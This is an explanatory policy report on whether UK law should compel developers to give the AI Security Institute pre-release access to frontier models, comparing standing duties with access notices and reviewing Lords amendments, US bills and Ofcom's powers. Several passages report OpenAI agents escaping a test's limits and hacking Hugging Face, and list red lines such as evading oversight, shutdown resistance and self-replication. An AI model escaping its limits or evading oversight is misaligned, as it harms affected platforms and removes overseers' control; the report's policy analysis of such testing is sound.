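# Standing access duties and discretionary access notices for testing frontier AI models in the UK

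## How the UK tests frontier models today and why compulsion is debated

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the UK, a government body called the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these models before release, with the developers' agreement. No British law requires developers to give AISI access. In early December 2026 ministers were still resisting such a law, although a Commons committee had just listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in the country's defences.

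If Parliament did legislate, it could impose a standing duty on developers or let a regulator issue access notices. Under a standing duty, Parliament would define a class of developers and a triggering event in advance, and every developer in that class would have to give access to its models for testing whenever the event occurred, without being asked. An access notice is a binding written demand to one named developer, so an official would decide case by case who must give access and when.

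### Access by agreement

The government set up AISI in 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, and originally called it the AI Safety Institute. It has more than 100 technical specialists but no regulatory powers, so it cannot fine a company, order a change to a model or hold back a release. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in April, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI's role is to build an evidence base on the risks of AI and to inform government decisions. AISI had tested more than 30 models by then.

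Pre-deployment access means a developer lets testers run a model before release. AISI's staff look at whether the model could help someone attack computer systems or build a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might escape human control. They also assess its safeguards, the measures meant to stop people misusing it, and suggest improvements. Some findings appear in the safety documents that developers publish alongside their models, and others go to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. Other outsiders also want early access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access by governments from access by independent evaluators and by cybersecurity researchers who use models to defend systems. The British debate is mostly about government access, though some people in it also discuss access for others.

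Developers agreed to voluntary pre-deployment testing at the November 2023 summit. Within a year, the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to access unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported.

Narayan gave a much more positive account on 8 July 2026, in oral evidence to the Business and Trade Committee published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He named three developers that give AISI pre-deployment access to their closed models: Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not name Meta or xAI. He said AISI had evaluated all of the three developers' recent core frontier models. He also said that no other country outside the United States had such access, and that to his knowledge no country outside the United States had obtained it through statute. None of the three companies trains its models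 in Britain, so Narayan believed they work with AISI because of the quality of its work.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, pressed Narayan on how good the access was. He pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee further detail. They may both be right, because testers can evaluate a model and still have too few days with it, or see a version that differs from the one the public gets. A voluntary agreement gives testers little ground to insist on more. Narayan called the access "very tenuous" and conceded that the UK cannot stop a release. A right to test models does not include that power,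 which would take an approval requirement, a rule that forbids release until a regulator consents.

Two months later, on 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. By 25 September, new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to bypass AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until American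 officials had checked them.

The Trump administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access", at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and gave no terms on which any developer had agreed to continue. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but added, as Stan reported, that a country relying on someone else's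 technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What a law could look like

An Act of Parliament is a law that both Houses have passed and the monarch has approved, and changing it normally takes another Act. Many Acts leave detail to regulations, which a minister makes under a power the Act grants. Parliament can usually reject regulations but not amend them, and a minister can replace them far more quickly than Parliament can pass a new Act. An Act on model testing might therefore cover "large" models and let a minister use regulations to set the scope threshold, which is the test that decides which models or developers the law covers. The threshold could, for example, be an amount of computing power used in training.

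Discretion is the freedom to choose that an Act leaves to whoever applies it. An Act usually gives a regulator discretion by providing that it "may", rather than "must", do something. That discretion is never unlimited, since a court can overturn a decision that goes beyond the Act, that follows an unfair procedure or that no reasonable body could have reached.

A standing duty applies automatically when a specified event, the trigger, occurs. Suppose an Act obliges anyone releasing a model above the threshold to give the regulator access 30 days beforehand. A developer planning to release such a model on 1 March would owe access by 30 January, whether or not anyone had asked for it. The trigger here is the planned release.

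Now suppose the Act provides only for access notices. The same developer does not have to give access until the regulator sends it a notice. The regulator might send one on 1 February requiring access to the model within 14 days. It might instead send one to a competitor, or send none at all.

Members of the House of Lords have drafted one clause that would create a standing access duty and another that would allow discretionary access notices. In either case, the regulator could be AISI, with new legal powers, or a new authority. No existing regulator is an obvious candidate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many regulators that each deal with some harms from AI, but no single body that co-ordinates them.

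### From a promise of binding rules to resistance

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promising binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a government drafting an AI bill to address the public-safety risks of frontier models, but Keir Starmer's government never introduced it. By April 2026 the government's position, as Narayan gave it in a written answer, was that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ...", which in practice means by existing sector regulators. This left open how to handle the few frontier models. In July, Narayan told MPs that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for AISI's access, but that anyone proposing to change a working mechanism had to show that the new one would deliver as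 much.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer, and for some weeks the government seemed slightly more open to compulsion. The first pressure for change came from an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) kept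 "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" on 23 September.

Little of this has turned into proposals on access. In the October statement Narayan promised to look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, and gave near-miss reporting and proper investigation of AI incidents as examples, but not a right to test models. The government has put more effort into diplomacy. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the prime minister has kept open the option of introducing protections before those negotiations end.

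### The arguments over compulsion

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms come to light, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute objected that AISI depends on companies' goodwill and has no link to anyone who can act on its findings, though it did not dispute AISI's skill. The objection about acting on findings goes beyond access, because a regulator that could compel testing but had no other powers could find a danger without being able to prevent it.

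Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a similar view in the autumn. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that it opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, whom it also questioned about their work with AISI. The inquiry's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, the second of which is "Lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee reasoned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to new models before release or disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

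The phrase "statutory powers" in the name of that gap suggests something a regulator may choose to use, which fits an access notice, but a standing duty would also fill the gap. The "statutory duty" on developers that the report mentions is a duty to prevent harm rather than to give access. The committee lists the power to halt a deployment as a separate gap, so under its scheme Parliament could give a regulator the right to test models without the power to halt their deployment.

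Business Quarter reported that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, used a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December to call for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, including open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). It said she compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Drug and aircraft makers face legal requirements, so the comparison suggests legal compulsion. But an industry-wide expectation without legal force would also meet much of what she asked for, and "independent researchers" need not mean a government body. Her speech is better evidence that the security services value early testing than that they want a particular law.

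Speaking on the BBC the next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a mandate. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away, as quoted in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). His main reason was that Britain depends on models developed largely in the United States and China, and might lose access to them if it legislated alone. Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026).

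Reynolds was talking about British firms and public bodies being unable to use the best models at all, while the officials were talking about testers being unable to see them early. The wider loss is plausible. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July the Commons science committee cited American restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies". However, Britain had no testing law that could have prompted those restrictions. Byrne's reply to Reynolds is that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a developer would rather give up its British customers than submit to testing. Reynolds presented that as a risk, not as something a company had announced.

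The September interruption weakens the government's case, though less than it first appears to. AISI's testers were presumably as capable in September as in July, so capability alone did not secure access. But the White House had asked for the delay, and a British Act does not bind the White House. A developer facing both a British access duty and the White House's request might have satisfied both only by keeping its model out of Britain, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

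He reportedly objected to making testing a legal duty. A power to send notices is milder on paper, since a regulator could leave it unused as long as developers cooperate. It is uncertain whether developers or the US government would see it as milder, and the officials' worry about a new regulator applies to both the duty and the power.

Five criteria are relevant to the choice between standing duties and discretionary notices: how well developers can predict what they will have to provide and when; how much administrative work the law creates for developers and the state; whether the regulator knows what to ask for and has the capacity to test what it receives; whether officials could use the law to target a company arbitrarily; and whether the law keeps up as models change.

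## What a standing access duty contains

To comply with a standing access duty, a developer must know whom the duty binds, what triggers it, what access to give, by when, and what happens if the regulator does nothing. The earlier example required anyone releasing a model above a threshold to give access 30 days beforehand. It specified who was bound, the trigger and the deadline, but not what "access" meant or what happened if the regulator never looked at the model.

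### The five parts

The duty has to bind a person, which in practice means a company. Several companies often work on the same model. One may train it, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public, so the Act has to place the duty on one of them or make them share it. The Act also needs a scope threshold, and who is covered depends on what it measures. Many proposals use the computing power used in training. A discussion draft in the US Congress instead covered developers with more than $500 million in revenues, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A revenue test would miss a start-up with a very capable model but few customers.

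A trigger works best when the developer and the regulator can both put a date on it. Release is usually easy to date, although companies often release a model to a few chosen customers weeks before everyone else. The end of training is harder to date, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run. Vague triggers can remain unclear for years. The US Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents counted, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

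Access can mean anything from typing questions into a model, as a customer would, to holding a copy of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Testers looking for dangerous abilities often want a version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a task they can't tell whether it could have done it. Those testing the safeguards need the version the public will get. A duty only to "give access" would not have let AISI verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 or given it more time with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Act, or regulations under it, would have to specify the version and a minimum number of testing days.

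Suppose the developer in the example hands over its model on 30 January and hears nothing from the regulator. If the law requires only access, the developer has complied and can release the model on 1 March. If the law also requires approval, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. Officials can be slow for reasons unrelated to the model, so a developer may care more about whether it needs approval than about the test itself.

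### Notification, self-testing and approval

A notification duty requires a developer to tell the regulator that a model exists or that an event has occurred. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set up a public register of large frontier developers and make them report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The register would show officials who the developers were and who owned them, but it would not give officials access to the models for testing.

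Other laws make developers report their own tests. The discussion draft with the revenue threshold would have them publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model. Officials would see the results, but the developer would have chosen the tests, run them and written them up. An access duty lets someone else test the model, including in ways the developer did not think of or preferred not to publish.

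Access and approval are easy to confuse because both come before release. An American framework separates them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US Commerce Department, must evaluate frontier models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. In June 2026 comments on the framework, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the evaluation requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

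That is a fair criticism of the framework as a way to control releases. But the developer would have to submit its model however few staff CAISI had, and testing can be useful even if the tester can't veto a release. AISI could keep advising developers and the security agencies under a duty that left the release decision to the developer.

### Baroness Kidron's "red lines" clause

The most developed British draft would require AISI to assess and approve certain AI products and services before anyone made them available in the UK. Each would have to be shown to be "not capable" of crossing seven red lines. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (independent) peer, tabled the draft as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative, added their names. The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations,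 which set cyber-security rules for essential services such as energy and water and for some digital companies. The amendment appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August.

As worded, the clause binds "AI products and services" rather than companies. A court would probably take that to mean the provider, but if one company trains a model and another sells it, the clause does not specify which of them must go to AISI.

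The product or service must also be a "relevant digital service" under the NIS Regulations, a category that covers online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as cloud computing. Kidron therefore tabled a second amendment that would add "an AI product or service" to the category, describing it as a way to probe whether the definition includes large language models and AI agents. Neither amendment defines an AI product or sets a threshold of computing power or capability. Kidron's explanatory note refers to "certain frontier AI products and services", but the clause has no such limit, so an AI photo editor could need AISI's approval just as the largest model would.

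The NIS Regulations exclude small firms. A further Kidron amendment would let the Information Commission or AISI bring a small firm under them if its service posed a risk disproportionate to its size. This would add some discretion to a standing duty, which is sensible because a small company can release a dangerous model.

Making the product or service available in the United Kingdom triggers the duty. The clause does not address staged releases, updates to an approved model or services already on sale when the law takes effect. The omission of updates matters most because developers change their models often. AISI would be assessing the same products continuously if every update needed fresh approval, but if no update did, a developer could get a less capable version approved and improve it afterwards.

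The clause never mentions access. It implies a duty to provide it, because AISI could hardly assess a model otherwise, but it gives AISI no stated right to weights, to a version without safeguards or to a set number of days. These gaps matter less than they would in a duty that covered only access, because AISI could withhold approval until it had what it needed. But that power is a risk for the developer, because AISI has no deadline and the product stays off the British market if AISI does nothing. The clause provides no appeal, no conditional approval and no procedure for withdrawing an approval.

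It also contains no penalty for going ahead without approval. A separate amendment in the same list, which would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres and AI systems in an emergency, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaching its requirements. Clement-Jones's own clause on AISI, which would create a discretionary power, does at least require ministers to make regulations on appeals and enforcement.

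The seven red lines would be hard to test against. They include evading human oversight or shutdown, self-replication, attacks on critical infrastructure, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and manipulating populations at scale. The last red line covers any other capability "found to compromise" data or services, but doesn't say who decides this. Getting a model to cross a line shows that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or another week of testing might have succeeded. The clause refers twice to "a given level of confidence" without specifying the level.

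The first red line is also poorly drafted. It borrows language from the NIS Regulations, which define security as a system's ability to resist actions that compromise its data. Read literally, the red line forbids an AI service from "resisting any action" that compromises data, even though a secure service should resist such actions. Kidron presumably meant to forbid resistance to human control.

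A harder problem is whether safeguards count. If "not capable" refers to the underlying model, some leading models would probably fail already, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. If it refers to the service as sold, with its filters and monitoring, a developer might pass, and AISI would have to judge whether the safeguards will work.

The Lords began the Bill's committee stage in Grand Committee on 1 September and continued it there on 3 September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. Grand Committee takes no votes and can amend a bill only if nobody present objects, so an amendment without the government's support cannot pass there. The list of remaining amendments that UK Parliament published on 4 September began at Clause 37, well after the point where the red lines would have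 been inserted.

The government did not adopt the clause. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government then tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber-security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies and test their models. On both accounts, developers would have no duty until ministers chose to use the power.

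### Two American bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a pure access duty. It would create an evaluation programme in the US Department of Energy and require any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill as introduced sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. It bars developers from deploying a covered model unless they are complying with the programme, and sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations.

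Under the bill, the developer has to take part in testing, but a model that did badly could still be released lawfully. The prohibition therefore enforces access without giving the Energy Department a veto over dangerous models. The bill also gives the energy secretary discretion to request code, training data and weights, which developers must then hand over. A British Act could likewise combine a standing duty to submit every covered model with a power to ask for more in particular cases.

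Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (2026) is closer to Kidron's clause. It would require developers to get approval from a regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers only to participate and cooperate.

Neither bill was law in early December 2026. Both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

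### Four hard cases

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of specialised data. Suppose a British company fine-tunes a model that AISI has already tested and sells the result to hospitals. The extra training might take a thousandth of the original computing power. The duty wouldn't apply to the company if the threshold counts only the new training, but counting the total would cover every fine-tuned version of every frontier model, and there could be thousands. Kidron's clause has no compute threshold, so the hospital product would appear to need its own approval.

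An Act could cover only fine-tuning that uses more than a set share of the computing power used to train the original model. That would spare the hospital supplier, but it would miss fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards, because this takes very little computing power. A better trigger might be any change that the company knows, or ought to know, weakens safeguards or adds a dangerous ability. That test would be less precise, and would depend on companies checking their changes for these effects.

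A duty triggered by release doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only inside the company. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill concerns models on their way to the market, and Kidron's requires approval before a service is "made available" in the UK, which most naturally means to customers. Yet a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. To cover internal use, an Act would need an earlier trigger, such as the first time the developer lets the model act on the company's systems without close supervision. It would also need to require a connection to Britain, because a British regulator has little basis for demanding a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all train their models outside the UK.

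The third case is a model trained just under the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model trains on. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens, takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶. Training it on one trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold but make it only slightly more capable. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could therefore stop training early.

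Any numerical threshold has this problem, even if it is kept up to date. Lowering it would cover models that now fall just short, but others would then fall just short of the new threshold, and there would be more models to test. The alternative is to let the regulator bring in a particular model from below the threshold, as Kidron proposed for small firms. Developers near the threshold would then lose some of the certainty it gave them.

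Open weights posted abroad are the hardest case. Suppose a Chinese laboratory uploads a model's weights to a website in another country, and people in Britain download them. The laboratory has arguably made the model available in the UK, which would mean it owed AISI access beforehand. But if it has no British staff, assets or customers, a fine would have little effect, and blocking one website would not remove the copies on others. Once the weights are public, AISI can download them without the laboratory's help. It has lost only the time to test the model before release, but that time matters more for open weights than for other models because the developer cannot recall them.

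A law could instead bind companies in Britain that build the model into their products. Smith argued that the government's October amendment could work in roughly this way, because the developer of an open-weight model might count as a critical supplier under the Bill if an energy company or data centre used the model. A British company that uses a model can be fined, and can be told to stop using it until someone has tested it. But it cannot provide pre-release access to a model that another company has already published.

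## What a discretionary access notice contains

An official with the power to send access notices can decide case by case on details such as which version of a model the testers need and for how many days, which a standing duty would have to fix in advance. Parliament would still have to decide who may send a notice and on what grounds, what the notice must contain, how long the developer has to comply, how the developer can object and what happens if it refuses.

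### The parts of a notice

A power to send notices given to AISI as it stands would legally belong to the secretary of state, because AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence. A developer might distrust a notice from a minister who was also negotiating with its home government. Parliament could make AISI an independent body or give the power to a new authority, though officials are already wary of creating a new regulator.

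The legal test is the condition the regulator must meet before sending a notice. It matters more than any other part because it determines when the regulator can act.

The government's amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in the list UK Parliament published on 26 August, are a guide to what an access notice should contain. They would let ministers direct operators of essential services, among others, to stop using a risky supplier's products or to change how they use them. Each direction must name the recipient, the supplier and the products concerned, give reasons unless national security requires secrecy, and allow a reasonable time to comply. An access notice would need equivalent details, as well as the model version, the kind of access, the number of testing days and who will do the testing.

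The deadline is hard to set just before a release. Fourteen days may be too few for a developer to prepare a version of the model without safeguards on a secure system, but a longer period could run past the release date. Access does not by itself delay a release, so the regulator has to know that a release is coming and send the notice early.

A developer can object by commenting on a draft of the notice or, once the notice is final, by challenging it in a court or tribunal. The Act should state whether the developer must give access while a challenge is pending. Otherwise the developer could release the model before a judge has ruled on the notice.

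### Lord Clement-Jones's "material risk" clause

The British draft closest to an access notice is an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones in the same August list. It would require the secretary of state to ensure that AISI has power to set safety standards for certain frontier AI systems, to inspect those systems and their developers' practices against the standards, and to order remedies, including suspension, when a system falls short. AISI could use these powers only where a system's capabilities "pose a material risk" to the security or resilience of the computer networks behind essential activities. That includes a risk of catastrophic harm or harm to national security, but only if the harm would result from those networks failing or being compromised.

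The clause would therefore not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but did not threaten any network, probably because the Bill focuses on cyber security.

The clause leaves most parts of the notice to regulations. Ministers would have to provide for "notice, representations, appeal and enforcement". They would also define a frontier AI system by its training compute, its capabilities or anything else they thought appropriate. A linked amendment in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* would add these regulations to a list in Clause 42 of the Bill, apparently so that both Houses would have to approve them. The clause does not define "inspect", which could mean running tests on a model or only reading the developer's records.

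It has one advantage over Baroness Kidron's clause, which is that it covers developers of AI systems as well as deployers and does not depend on a release, so AISI could inspect a model that a company was using only internally.

The material-risk condition applies to all three powers (setting standards, inspection and remedies), and AISI may inspect a system only to check whether it meets the standards. Read literally, these rules would make AISI wait for a dangerous system to appear, then write standards for it before inspecting it. Applying the condition only to inspection and remedies would easily fix this.

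### Showing a risk before testing the model

It is unclear where AISI would get its evidence. AISI tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous, but under this clause it would have to know that before it could insist on a test. The powers also arise where a system's capabilities "pose" a risk, rather than where AISI believes they do. A court might therefore decide for itself whether the risk exists, and AISI could then have to prove the danger without having tested the model.

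AISI would have some evidence. Its tests of the developer's previous model would give a baseline, and a successor trained with more computing power is rarely less capable. The developer might have shared its own results, or American testers at CAISI might have passed on theirs. Sometimes an incident would be enough. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, AISI could probably have shown that the agents posed a material risk to networks, although it would still have had to link that risk to essential activities.

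But this evidence is likely to be weakest when a notice would be most useful. A new developer has no earlier model for comparison, and one that has stopped cooperating does not share its results. Earlier tests are also a poor guide to a model much more capable than its predecessor. Once a model is on sale, AISI can collect evidence by using it as a customer would. The clause would therefore work better for testing models already on the market than for testing them before deployment.

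Parliament could choose a lower test. Under the government's amendment on risky suppliers, a minister could issue a direction if they consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. A court would normally review only whether that judgement was reasonable.

Under a legal standard of what the regulator "reasonably requires", AISI would have to show only that it needed access to do its job, not that there was a risk. It could send a notice to a new developer because it had never tested any of that company's models, which is a good reason to test them even without evidence of danger.

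That test works only if the regulator has a defined function, and no Act gives AISI one. Parliament would first have to define one, such as assessing whether frontier models could cause serious harm to the public. If Parliament defined the function broadly, AISI could demand almost anything, and other parts of the Act would have to provide any protection against singling out one company.

It would make sense to use the lower test for access and the material-risk test for suspension. Suspending a model usually costs its developer far more than a fortnight of testing does, and AISI would have its test results by the time it considered suspension. The Clement-Jones clause uses the same test for access and suspension.

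### Ofcom's information notices

Ofcom, the communications regulator, already uses notices under a test that is easy to meet. Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which regulates social media, search engines and pornography sites, lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for "exercising, or deciding whether to exercise" its online safety functions. Ofcom can therefore ask questions to find out whether it has a reason to act, which avoids the circularity in the Clement-Jones clause. Its demands must be proportionate to how it will use the information, and it cannot demand legally privileged material.

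Ofcom can send a notice to a regulated service or anyone else who appears to have the information it wants. A similar power for AI could apply to a cloud company that had rented computing power to a developer. Each notice must describe the information, explain why Ofcom needs it, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of not complying. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies.

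Besides demanding existing documents, Ofcom can make a company generate new information, carry out a test and let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, how its algorithms work. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice before the company has to arrange remote viewing. Ofcom's *online safety information gathering guidance* has separate parts on notices that require a test and notices that require remote viewing.

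The section 100 power is probably the closest British law comes to compulsory model testing. But under section 100 the company carries out the test while Ofcom watches, whereas AISI's testers run their own tests and can change them as they learn more about a model. A power copied from section 100 would therefore also have to let the regulator's staff operate the model themselves.

Failing to comply with a notice is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. Anyone who knowingly gives false information in response, or destroys information to keep it from Ofcom, can go to prison for up to two years. The named manager also commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company from committing one. Ofcom can also impose fines without going to a criminal court, up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue for the most serious breaches of the Act.

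Ofcom uses notices routinely. A spokesperson called collecting information from companies the basis of Ofcom's work, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026). In February it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request.

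The three companies went to the High Court. *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) called the case the first legal test of the power. X said no regulator had ever sent it a more burdensome request. The court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, it found that the companies had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

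TikTok had also argued that Ofcom decided in 2024 that it wanted a database of such information and looked for a legal justification afterwards. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains why this argument failed. A regulator may want information before it has formally considered using its powers, so long as it keeps an open mind, and Ofcom had consulted before it sent the final notices. AISI would have good reason to consult too, since this would give the developer a hearing and help AISI defend the notice in court.

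Koopman (2026), in *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling*, expects companies to find it harder to resist Ofcom after the ruling. But the ruling came eight months after the notices. Ofcom can still use moderation statistics after a delay like that, whereas the same delay would prevent AISI from testing a model before release if the release was only a month away.

The same Act also requires Ofcom to send every provider of a "categorised" service, which broadly means the largest ones, a yearly notice requiring it to publish a transparency report. The companies argued that Ofcom was using section 100 to get round the limits on these reports, which could not have begun before June 2026. The court accepted that a public body cannot use a general power to escape the safeguards on a more specific one, but it found that the two powers had different purposes, as Administrative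 Court Blog explains. The reports are for publication, while section 100 gives Ofcom information for its own use, some of which it might not be allowed to publish. An AI law that combined a standing duty with a notice power would invite the same argument, so it should state the purpose of each.

### When 4chan did not answer

In 2025 the American message board 4chan ignored two notices from Ofcom, one asking for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and the other for its revenue. That October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each day it failed to answer, for up to 60 days. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. When Ofcom later renewed a demand for £520,000 in fines, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

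In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), Byrne, who is not a neutral source, quotes the American court's opinion. The court observed that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, because 4chan says it has no presence elsewhere, and that 4chan could seek the protection of American courts. This was a passing remark and did not decide whether Ofcom could enforce a fine. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money".

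Few of the other companies that Ofcom has fined have paid either. Griffiths (2026) counted 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. An account quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports that four of the other nine had blocked British users and three had carried on unchanged. These figures cover breaches of all kinds and leave out every company that answered its notice.

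Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, explained that small overseas services owed most of the unpaid fines. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a British regulator could enforce a fine against them much more easily than against 4chan. Enforcing a fine against a foreign laboratory with no British office would be as hard as enforcing one against 4chan.

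Fines can also come too late. In November 2026 Ofcom found that Meta had given inaccurate answers to five questions in two notices sent under an older law, the Communications Act 2003 (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information*, 2026). The fine, which Digital Policy Alert puts at £450,000, was trivial for Meta and came more than two years after Ofcom sent the first notice. A developer eager to release a model might willingly accept a fine like that. A ban on deployment, as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would be harder to disregard.

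### A power held in reserve

Someone can support a notice power without wanting the regulator to use it often. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the general argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base, by persuading companies to comply. If a company refuses, the regulator moves up to warnings, then penalties, and finally withdrawing its licence. It moves back down once the company cooperates.

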